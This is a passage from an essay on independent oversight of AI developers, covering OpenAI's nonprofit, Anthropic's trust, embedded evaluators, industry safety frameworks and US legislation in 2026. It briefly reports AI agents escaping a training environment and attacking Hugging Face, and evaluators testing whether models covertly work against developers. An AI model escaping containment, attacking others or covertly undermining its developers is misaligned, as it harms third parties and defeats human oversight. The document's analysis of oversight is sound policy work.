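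The history of cooperation is also more mixed than Koonin's examples suggest. Gan points out that the United States and the Soviet Union limited their strategic weapons, and that nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The countries in Gan's model are as self-interested as Koonin assumes, but they can still sustain a pause for a time.

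That result depends heavily on what governments believe about the danger. In Gan's example, the risk of catastrophe is 40% if both countries race and 10% if both pause. If both governments instead think the risk is 10% whatever they do, the gain from cooperating falls from 1.5 to 0.6, and the inspectors would need about 49 months to catch a cheat instead of 6.9, so no agreement is possible. Koonin's prediction follows fairly directly if governments see AI mainly as a source of power and wealth, but self-interest can support restraint if they come to see a race as a serious threat to themselves.

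His point about benefits is harder to answer. Letting people keep today's models would satisfy some of them, but they would still miss whatever better models might have done, and that loss would grow with every year of a pause.

Koonin does accept narrower agreements, for example on AI systems that design biological weapons or attack the systems that control nuclear weapons. Countries would give up little benefit under such agreements, and an inspectorate would need only limited powers. In a companion paper for the Hoover Institution, the historian Niall Ferguson goes further and calls for rapid US–Chinese détente based on AI arms control.

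Koonin wants American developers to keep detailed records of their models' abilities, safety tests and incidents for a government body to inspect, but he opposes requiring approval before releases. He wants the United States to stay in the lead because he expects American developers to be more accountable than their foreign rivals. That accountability could disappear under a later president or a different leading company, so anyone who shares his view has a reason to want domestic checks that would survive such a change.

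## What AI companies have bound themselves to

AI companies have already set up several checks on themselves without waiting for a law or treaty. The oldest is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, which has survived partly because of a dispute over who would run the company.

### OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI began as a nonprofit laboratory in December 2015, partly because its founders feared what Google might do with DeepMind. By the summer of 2017 they had concluded that a nonprofit could not raise enough money for the computers they needed, and had begun negotiating the terms of a for-profit company. Musk wanted to own most of the shares, control the board and be chief executive, though he said his control would soon shrink.

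Brockman and Sutskever sent their email warning against a dictatorship during these talks, and Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made it public. They also asked a fourth founder, Sam Altman, why he cared so much about becoming chief executive. Musk told them to start something of their own or keep OpenAI a nonprofit. The talks collapsed, and Musk left the board in February 2018.

OpenAI's founders reasoned much as the insurance theory predicts. None of them knew who would end up in charge, and each feared that someone else would, as did the three political camps that negotiated South Korea's constitution in 1987. Unlike those camps, the founders never agreed on a new check on power. The nonprofit stayed in control because no founder would accept control by another. When OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, the nonprofit's board remained in charge of it.

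In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Many of them stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but they could not run the company without the employees who sided with him.

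Nonprofit control had stronger defenders outside the company. American charities cannot simply give away their assets, and state attorneys general enforce that rule. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that the nonprofit give up control of the business in return for shares. It dropped the idea in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The restructuring that October left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26% of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. This partly answers Hobbes, because by choosing to be a charity in 2015, the founders had given outsiders a say that later managers could not cancel.

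The Foundation is less independent than its powers suggest. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website run by critics of the restructuring, points out that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The agreement with California required one more director who served only the Foundation. OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to fill that role in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline.

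The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to hold back a model. Critics doubt that OpenAI has given the committee enough staff, or that a few part-time directors can do the work. They add that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which dealt with severe risks, just before a swarm of its AI agents escaped a training environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

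### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, several of whose founders had worked at OpenAI, chose a different legal device. In 2023 it announced a Long-Term Benefit Trust with five trustees, who hold a special class of stock that lets them elect some of Anthropic's directors at first and, in stages, a majority of the board. Anthropic picked the first trustees, who choose their own successors after consulting the company. Trustees cannot own shares in Anthropic, so they don't profit from its growth.

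The trustees get advance notice of some major corporate decisions, but they do not test models or publish findings. If they thought a release was dangerous, they would have to rely on their elected directors to overrule the chief executive. That could be hard. When OpenAI's board fired its chief executive in 2023, he was back within days.

A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, a provision Anthropic included in case the experiment went wrong. The shareholders may soon be different people, because Anthropic is preparing to list its shares on the stock market.

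A trust inside Anthropic might protect the founders' aims from the company's own future managers and investors, but it does not restrain OpenAI or Google. It is therefore closest to policy insurance against turnover inside the company.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board deals with posts on Facebook and Instagram, not the release of AI models, but it has a longer record than any of the AI arrangements. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, proposed an independent appeals body in 2018, when the company was being heavily criticized for how it handled speech and personal data. Meta chose four co-chairs and then chose the other early members with them. The company paid $130 million into a trust, and later promised another $150 million, so that it could not cut off the board's money after an unwelcome ruling.

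Meta's Oversight Board publishes its decisions, and Meta has promised to obey its rulings on particular posts and accounts unless doing so would break the law. The board's advice on general policy does not bind Meta. In May 2021 the board upheld the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts but objected that the company had set no time limit. Meta then limited the suspension to two years.

Meta's Oversight Board relies largely on the company for information. In 2021, after journalists exposed the scale of a programme that shielded prominent users from normal enforcement, the board complained that the company had not been fully forthcoming about it. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised the company for acting hastily and departing from its usual procedure, but it had no power to stop the changes.

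Hirschl and Levinson argue that some politicians support courts because somebody else then takes the blame for decisions that will anger people whichever way they go. That motive explains the companies' commitments better than fear of a rival, which explains almost none of them.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, which began in October 2026, gives outsiders a much closer view. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company laptops. They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

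Anthropic does not pay METR for the work. METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees and relies on individuals, foundations and public bodies, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026. METR could therefore survive losing access to Anthropic, whereas the auditors in Gujarat depended for their fees on the factories they inspected. SE Gyges objects that METR has too few people for the job, which money can only partly fix because few people have the necessary skills. Christiano's career shows how small the field is. He founded the research centre METR grew out of, was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust, and now helps govern OpenAI's Foundation.

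Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These limits on redaction are tighter than those for METR's October assessment.

METR's access has already improved what the public knows. METR (2026) found in a May 2026 review that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risk from AI that automates research, and said it expected Anthropic to revise its report. In August Anthropic announced that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private report that METR read, in which the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate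 was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's statement was not false, but only someone who had seen the private report could have known how close the estimate was to two.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic had promised to admit outside evaluators, Altman promised that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access" too. On 16 November OpenAI announced its first agreements, with four organisations:

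- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It sets its own priorities within that run.
- **Transluce** has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.
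- **Goodfire** studies what happens inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

The terms are narrower than Altman's promise. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access, though Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about any such model, and the public has no other way of examining them.

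Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says it is essential that Apollo has the right to explain the limits of its work publicly. Those limits matter most for information that Apollo learns from employees. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the rule that Apollo can publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may still report the refusal.

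NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed allowed to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

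*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, one of several principles it set out in September. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw that others could exploit, but harder to justify for a merely embarrassing finding. Goodfire's position is also awkward. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and although Goodfire turned the idea down, Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work.

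### The October dismissals

Between Altman's promise and these agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

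The researchers reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies said. Companies need rules about confidential information, and some people who break them will be safety researchers. But whichever account is right, an OpenAI employee who had noticed something worrying that autumn would have had good reason to hesitate before telling an evaluator, and evaluators depend on such people to tell them where to look. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's staff as colleagues makes it less risky to talk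 to them, although Anthropic could withdraw it.

### Where these checks fall on the scale

| Arrangement | Strongest power | Who could end or weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's safety committee | Forbid a release | The Foundation's board, within limits agreed with state attorneys general |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect directors, who could forbid a release | A supermajority of shareholders |
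| Meta's Oversight Board | Overrule Meta on individual posts | Meta, by declining to provide new money |
| METR at Anthropic | Publish findings | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Publish findings, with more restrictions | OpenAI, by not renewing the pilots |

The people who can stop an AI company from releasing a model don't have the best independent information about it. METR and Apollo can investigate models closely but cannot delay their release. OpenAI's safety committee can block a release, but it is part of a board made up almost entirely of the company's own directors.

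Transluce's agreement with OpenAI partly connects the two. OpenAI's safety committee will receive Transluce's complete findings, including anything the company removes from the public version, and Transluce can take disputes directly to the committee. This will make it hard for the directors to claim later that they weren't informed. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. No company has yet promised to act on what its evaluators find.

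### Safety frameworks across the industry

Most AI companies have nothing as developed as these arrangements, but twelve have published safety frameworks that describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Measure | Score |
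|---|---|
| Highest company (Anthropic) | 34% |
| Median company | 18% |
| Lowest company (Cohere) | 8% |
| A company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve | 54% |

Governance showed the largest gap between what companies typically did and what at least one of them already did. The median score was 20%, while a company that copied its peers' best governance practices would have scored 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, and only Anthropic gave any detail about an executive responsible for risk. Boards and audit committees are familiar from other industries, so the low scores are unlikely to be due to companies not knowing how to build them.

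The wording is often as weak as the structures. Most of the frameworks say that a company "may consider" serious steps such as a pause, and it is unclear who would make the final decision. Several measure a model's risk against what competitors have already released. This keeps a cautious company from falling behind, but if every company does it, each can justify lower standards by pointing to the others. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. After that study, in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

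These scores deserve some caution because Stelling and colleagues all work or have worked at SaferAI, which helped write the standard they graded against. They also scored what companies had written down, so a careful company with a vague document would score below a careless one with a good document. Even so, a document that leaves nearly every decision to the company gives an outside body little to enforce. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six ways of governing AI, from American sentencing software to the EU's AI Act, and judged the voluntary commitments of leading developers to have the weakest institutional design. That is one analyst's rating, but voluntary commitments are also the main thing governing the most capable models.

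### Hall's case against company constitutions

Andy Hall, the political economist who wrote *The Enlightened Absolutists*, thinks better documents would not solve the problem. He accepts that Anthropic's constitution for Claude takes the danger of concentrated power seriously. It tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. But Hall points out that Anthropic, which trains Claude, could retrain it to believe that whatever Anthropic does is ethical. This safeguard does not restrain Anthropic, because the company can remove it by ordinary engineering.

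He takes three lessons from constitutional history: divide power among several bodies, attach consequences to breaking the rules, and build institutions that outlast their founders. He answers the objection that boards and shareholders already restrain companies by arguing that a developer with a decisive lead might be able to outwit its regulators and competitors and sway public opinion. He concludes that the restraints must exist before the capability does. He answers the objection that restraining companies is the government's job by saying that nothing prevents a company from acting first.

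The only task of Hall's proposed outside board would be to prevent an AI dictatorship by a company, a government or an AI system. He would let employees as well as the board trigger the 90-day delay, by petition, because engineers may see a danger first. He notes that before the Challenger disaster and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, managers overruled or ignored employees who had seen problems. After OpenAI's dismissals, employees might want their names on such a petition kept confidential.

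Hall's design depends on a contract that Anthropic could not rewrite alone. This may be its weakest point, because the two parties can always agree to change the contract. If Anthropic influenced who sat on the board, it could eventually find a board willing to agree. Enforcing the contract would also require someone with the right to sue and a court willing to order compliance quickly, since money paid years later would not undo a release. OpenAI's charity status has held up better because state officials, whom OpenAI does not appoint, can enforce it. Hall has some experience of the difficulty of enforcing such contracts because he worked on oversight at Meta, whose board he cites as a model of enforcement by contract.

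Anthropic's constitution partly answers Hall's criticism. It says the company has internal mechanisms meant to stop it from training or using Claude harmfully, and aims to strengthen them in ways that make it easier for outsiders to trust the company. Nine months after Hall's essay, METR got some of what he had asked for, including a view of internal deliberations and the freedom to raise an alarm. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given an outside evaluator the power to delay a release.

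### Why the companies agreed

Most of these arrangements are a bad deal under the insurance formula, because they bind only the company that accepts them and so don't protect it from rivals. A company that accepts one presumably expects some other benefit.

Concern for their reputations may explain why Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators. Both made the promise within about two months of the Hugging Face attack, when the public was newly alarmed about AI. Fear of losing a close race explains the timing less well, because the lead had been changing hands every few weeks or months for over two years, and neither company had made such a promise before the attack.

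Investors gave Anthropic another reason. IT之家 reports that the company expected its share listing to value it at more than $2 trillion, needed to assure buyers that safety problems would not hinder the company, and devoted much of its presentation to safety. Recruitment probably mattered too, given Amodei's account of why people join. The threatened walkout at OpenAI in 2023 showed how much a developer depends on its staff, though the staff used their power to defeat the board's check on the company.

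The companies may also hope to avoid stricter laws, since a government may feel less need to require audits that already happen voluntarily. Anthropic signed the White House Accord, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI presents its pilots as a way of keeping that pledge. But Amodei wants legislation, and after the Hugging Face attack OpenAI asked California's governor for stronger rules, including independent audits. The companies could instead be trying to shape a law they expect anyway.

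The design of these arrangements reveals more about the companies' motives than the timing does. A company seeking insurance would want every laboratory to have inspectors who are hard to remove. Anthropic has pressed for wide coverage, and something close to it happened early in 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But that was a one-off pilot, and Anthropic kept the right to end METR's present access at any time. A company mainly concerned with reassuring the public would choose much the same terms, because the public can immediately see an inspector who publishes, and the company gives up little by admitting one it can dismiss.

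OpenAI's behaviour resembles what Finkel found among Latin American governments, which announced judicial reforms readily and put off the difficult part. Altman made a broad promise soon after his rival did, and OpenAI delivered a narrower version two months later. OpenAI may have been cautious, since a pilot is a sensible way to start something this sensitive. The wider access that Transluce expects in early 2027 will be a better test. The companies were competing for trust, and the speed of Altman's promise supports Hall's prediction that the first company to accept outside oversight would make it embarrassing for others to refuse.

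The 2017 OpenAI emails are still the best evidence of a company's leaders thinking of oversight as insurance. They date from when OpenAI had no product, outside shareholders or lead to protect. By the end of 2024 it had all three and was proposing to remove the nonprofit from control.

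## What governments have done about independent AI oversight

In 2023, leading AI companies asked Congress for stronger oversight than any they have since accepted voluntarily. That May, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke those licences. In September, the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, proposed a licensing regime under an "independent oversight body". Industry leaders repeatedly endorsed that idea before Congress, as Wilf-Townsend recounts in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (2026).

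The agency would have covered every American developer, so accepting it would not have put any of them at a disadvantage to the others. The timing also fit the insurance theory fairly well, since nobody knew which company would lead in AI or which party would win the presidency in 2024. But a company risks very little by endorsing an agency at a hearing, and Congress never passed the law.

In July 2023, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and two colleagues made a more modest proposal, which Hadfield (2026) restates in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*. Developers would register their most advanced models and tell the government confidentially how they had built and tested them, but would not have to meet any safety standard. Commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so the government could quickly halt a model's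 use by suspending its registration.

President Joe Biden instead used an executive order to place some requirements on developers of powerful models. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* points out that Trump rescinded the order in the first week of his second term. Because a president can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature, an order gives almost no protection against a hostile successor.

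### Anthropic's two disputes with the government

In late February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its ban on using its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for foreign entities. He also announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

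Anthropic sued in March. Axios' *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon's ban on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, suspended the designation later that month. In August she ruled it unlawful. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she wrote that invoking national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She also noted that the Pentagon had kept trying to work with Anthropic after the designation, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

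Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) mentions that Biden appointed Judge Lin, so a judge chosen under one president was restraining the next one's administration, much as the insurance theory predicts. Anthropic did not have to do anything to create this protection, because the courts already existed.

The protection was incomplete, though. The news site MeriTalk reports that in Anthropic's parallel case in Washington, an appeals court declined to halt the Pentagon's restrictions while the case continued. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* quotes an under secretary, Emil Michael, insisting that the designation still applied within the department and its suppliers.

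The second dispute was about the release of models. In June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models yet, after two months of limited release during which it briefed the government. Three days later, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an export-control directive. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees. In practice, the company had to withdraw the models from everyone.

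Anthropic says that the directive did not explain the security concern in detail and that the government did not publish it. The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

The US government can therefore stop people from using a model, and much faster than any board or auditor proposed so far could. But it has no independent body to decide when it should. Wilf-Townsend accepts that officials had reason to worry about tools that could help with cyberattacks. However, the public had to choose between evidence the government would not disclose and a rebuttal from a company with an obvious interest. He adds that the government's actions seemed to focus on Anthropic even though its competitors may have been in a similar position.

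### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

On 29 June, the day before the directive stopped applying to Anthropic's models, the Supreme Court made an independent federal AI agency much harder to create. The case was about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. A 1914 statute let the president dismiss FTC commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court had upheld that protection in 1935, after President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner whom Roosevelt's predecessor had reappointed.

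Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025, telling them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court overruled the 1935 decision by six votes to three and held that the president may remove at will anyone who exercises executive power on his behalf. The majority reasoned that the FTC exercises this power because it makes binding rules, investigates businesses and takes them to court.

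An agency that licensed AI models and punished violations would do much the same. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that the dissenting justices expected many other agencies to lose their protection, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission licenses nuclear power plants and is probably the closest existing equivalent to the AI agency Altman described.

The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day by five votes to four. It relied on what Jones Day (2026), another law firm, describes as a historical tradition of independent monetary policy, but an AI regulator has no such tradition to cite.

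The Court also left open whether officials who exercise no executive power can keep their protection from dismissal. Congress might therefore be able to protect a body that only studies AI models and publishes what it finds, though the Court declined to say exactly where executive power begins. A body that could delay a release or impose a fine would almost certainly be exercising executive power, so Congress may have to choose between an overseer that can stop a developer and one that the president cannot dismiss.

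In the insurance formula, the ruling lowers *s*, the probability that a check survives a change of power. In the earlier example, protection is worth 0.09 if the body is certain to survive, and the premium is 0.05. If a commission with protected terms had an 80% chance of staying independent under a new president, a governing party would gain 0.022 by creating it. If the new president could replace the commissioners at will and that chance fell to 30%, the party would lose 0.023.

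The fall is smaller for a developer that mainly fears a rival company, because an agency under presidential control could still restrain whichever company took the lead, if the president wanted it to. The developer's protection would then depend on the leading company's relationship with the White House.

*Slaughter* also reduces what a president gives up by creating an AI agency, because he can now control it while he is in office. But the next president will control it too. A party that expects to lose the presidency might reasonably prefer no licensing agency to one that its opponents could use to punish companies or favour their friends.

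### Private regulators as a buffer

Wilf-Townsend proposes moving some of the oversight work outside the government. Supporters of private regulators used to argue mainly that such regulators could hire scarce technical experts and adapt quickly, while government agencies have civil-service pay scales and take years to write rules. He thinks the events of 2026 add a political reason, because a president cannot fire the head of a private auditor.

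Under his approach, a federal agency would still license the auditors or award their contracts, but politicians would have fewer chances to interfere than with an agency they direct every day. Long contracts and a formal process for ending them would protect the auditors further. Auditors could also help the public judge a claim that a model was too dangerous to release. He would leave national security reviews with the government, and he does not think complete independence is possible or desirable, since somebody has to answer to voters.

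The argument also applies to governments that are too friendly to AI companies. If a few "national champions" dominate the industry, Wilf-Townsend expects presidents to be tempted to trade lenient regulation for political support. An auditor whose contract outlasts a president's time in office would have less reason to go along with such a deal.

The most developed version in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". This private verifier would assess how the developer manages catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses only internally, and report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a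 think tank, praises the bill for letting methods change instead of writing detailed technical standards into law.

The verifier could not itself stop a release. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The secretary would have to give written reasons, an improvement on June's directive, but would not need anyone else's agreement. A Commerce official would also grant and revoke the verifiers' licences. The bill lists grounds for revocation, but one is that new technology has made the verifier's methods obsolete, and a hostile official could probably claim that about almost any method in AI.

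The FRONTIER Act would do even less to restrain the government's own use of AI, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes any "lawful activity of the Federal Government". It would give little protection to a party worried about what the next president might do with AI.

LawAI objects that under the main proposals, developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers, which would give the verifiers a financial reason to be lenient. Wilf-Townsend concedes this danger, citing the Gujarat experiment and the credit-rating agencies whose work contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and would have Congress's auditors report each year on whether they are. It would not assign verifiers at random or pay them from a common fund, two parts of the reform that worked in Gujarat.

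LawAI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated the risk would lose money, so it would have a reason to investigate carefully. Insurance should work better for accidents that lead to claims than for a disaster too large for any insurer to cover. It would not protect a company from a hostile president.

A private verifier is harder for the president to control than a government agency, but easier for a developer to influence. That trade-off might be worthwhile with better rules on who chooses and pays the verifier. Wilf-Townsend warns that even then, the Supreme Court may limit how much regulatory power the government can give private organisations.

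### State laws

*Slaughter* is about the president's power over federal officials, so it does not affect state agencies. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes the Illinois law as a response to similar laws in California and New York, with independent audits as its main addition. Connecticut's law, by contrast, makes participation optional.

| State law | Main requirement | Does it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|
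| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Yes, but mainly to disclose |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Yes, but mainly to disclose |
| Illinois, SB 315 (signed in July 2026) | Undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 | Yes, to undergo the audit |
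| Connecticut's pilot | None: the state may approve up to five private verifiers, whose certification would help a company in court | No |

These laws are more binding than the agreements that give METR and other assessors access to Anthropic and OpenAI, because a developer cannot repeal a law or cancel an audit it dislikes. But the laws mostly give outsiders information, and none creates an inspectorate that must approve a model before its release.

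A state legislature could repeal its own law, and Congress could override every state's laws. The FRONTIER Act would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Asterisk reports that the Trump administration has also tried to weaken state AI laws without waiting for Congress, including by making some federal infrastructure money depend on how a state regulates AI.

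These laws fit the insurance theory poorly. Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers in all four states and were in little danger of losing them. They may have been responding to their weakness in Washington, but concern about AI itself is a simpler explanation because the laws restrain companies rather than the president. A response to weakness in Washington would resemble de Figueiredo and Vanden Bergh's finding about Democratic legislatures that faced a Republican governor.

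Proposals for private verifiers have had mixed success in US states. California's SB 813 would have given developers some protection from lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private organisation. LawAI reports that the bill failed this session and that Virginia has told a state commission to study the use of private verifiers.

### The midterm elections as a test

Before the November 2026 elections, Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress, but the president's party usually loses seats in midterms. If Republicans feared what a Democratic president might do with AI after 2028, their best chance to set limits was to pass a law before the new Congress met in January 2027. Chile's outgoing government was in a similar position in 1989, when it made the central bank autonomous.

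Republican leaders showed little interest in independent oversight. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said of the AI companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already had tremendous power over the companies. According to the insurance theory, a party that may lose the White House should worry about that power. Roll Call reported that no AI safety bill seemed to have enough support to pass.

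Several bills did attract members of both parties. The table shows who would hold the strongest powers under each.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would hold the power |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) and others | The commerce secretary, advised by private verifiers |
| Testing of advanced AI | Josh Hawley (Republican), Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | The Energy Department |
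| Compulsory "kill switch" and shutdown orders | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | The Department of Homeland Security |
| Company-controlled "kill switch" | John Kennedy (Republican) | The companies |

None of these proposals would create a strong overseer that a future president could not control. In 2023, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal wanted an independent body to oversee AI, but their newer bill gives the work to a department whose head the president can fire. Hawley now says he wants to put "a little more process" around testing that the administration already does informally. The two senators may have settled for what could pass.

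None of the bills became law before the election either. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, had hoped that a committee would take it up that month and add rules on containing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By late September, the only AI measure that Congress could plausibly still pass before the election was about electricity costs, according to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026).

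Fear of AI explains the interest in these bills better than fear of losing power. Subramanyam proposed his containment rules after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were also negotiating a bill. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that, according to people familiar with their talks, the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that AI could cause human extinction. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors mention catastrophic risk, American competitiveness and the value of a single national standard, but not what a later government might do.

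The suspension of state laws is the part of the FRONTIER Act that looks most like insurance. Republicans who expected to lose Congress had a reason to set a national standard while they could still shape it. But the suspension would be policy insurance against stricter regulation, and would reduce the number of bodies able to check a developer. It would also expire after three years, and Democratic sponsors accepted it too.

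Democrats, who were out of power, had a more immediate reason to want limits on the executive. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, called for independent testing. Trahan, whose bill would have the Commerce Department handle AI safety, argued that this would let the public follow work that national security agencies would keep hidden. But the department had sent Anthropic an unpublished directive in June.

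Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress from January (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). There is no public sign that the defeated Republicans have since moved towards an independent check on AI. Before the vote, Kennedy told Everett and Gold (2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*) that an AI bill would be impossible before the midterms and probably also in the weeks before the new Congress meets.

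So the prediction failed, but the test was a fairly weak one. Republicans lost Congress but kept the presidency, and with it the power to veto laws they disliked. Trump cannot run again in 2028, so he has less personal reason than his party to care who controls the executive branch next. AI was rarely a leading issue in the campaign. After *Slaughter*, Republicans who wanted a protected federal regulator could not simply have copied the FTC.

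The next two years should be a better test. Members of the new Congress want stronger rules, but any bill will have to survive the president's veto, as Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. Each party will therefore need the other to pass anything, and each could win the presidency in 2028. Mexico's PRI and its main opponents were in a similar position when they agreed to strengthen the Supreme Court in 1994. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, hopes the result will be light regulation, and the two parties might well agree on weak rules instead of a strong overseer.

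### How the targeted company responded

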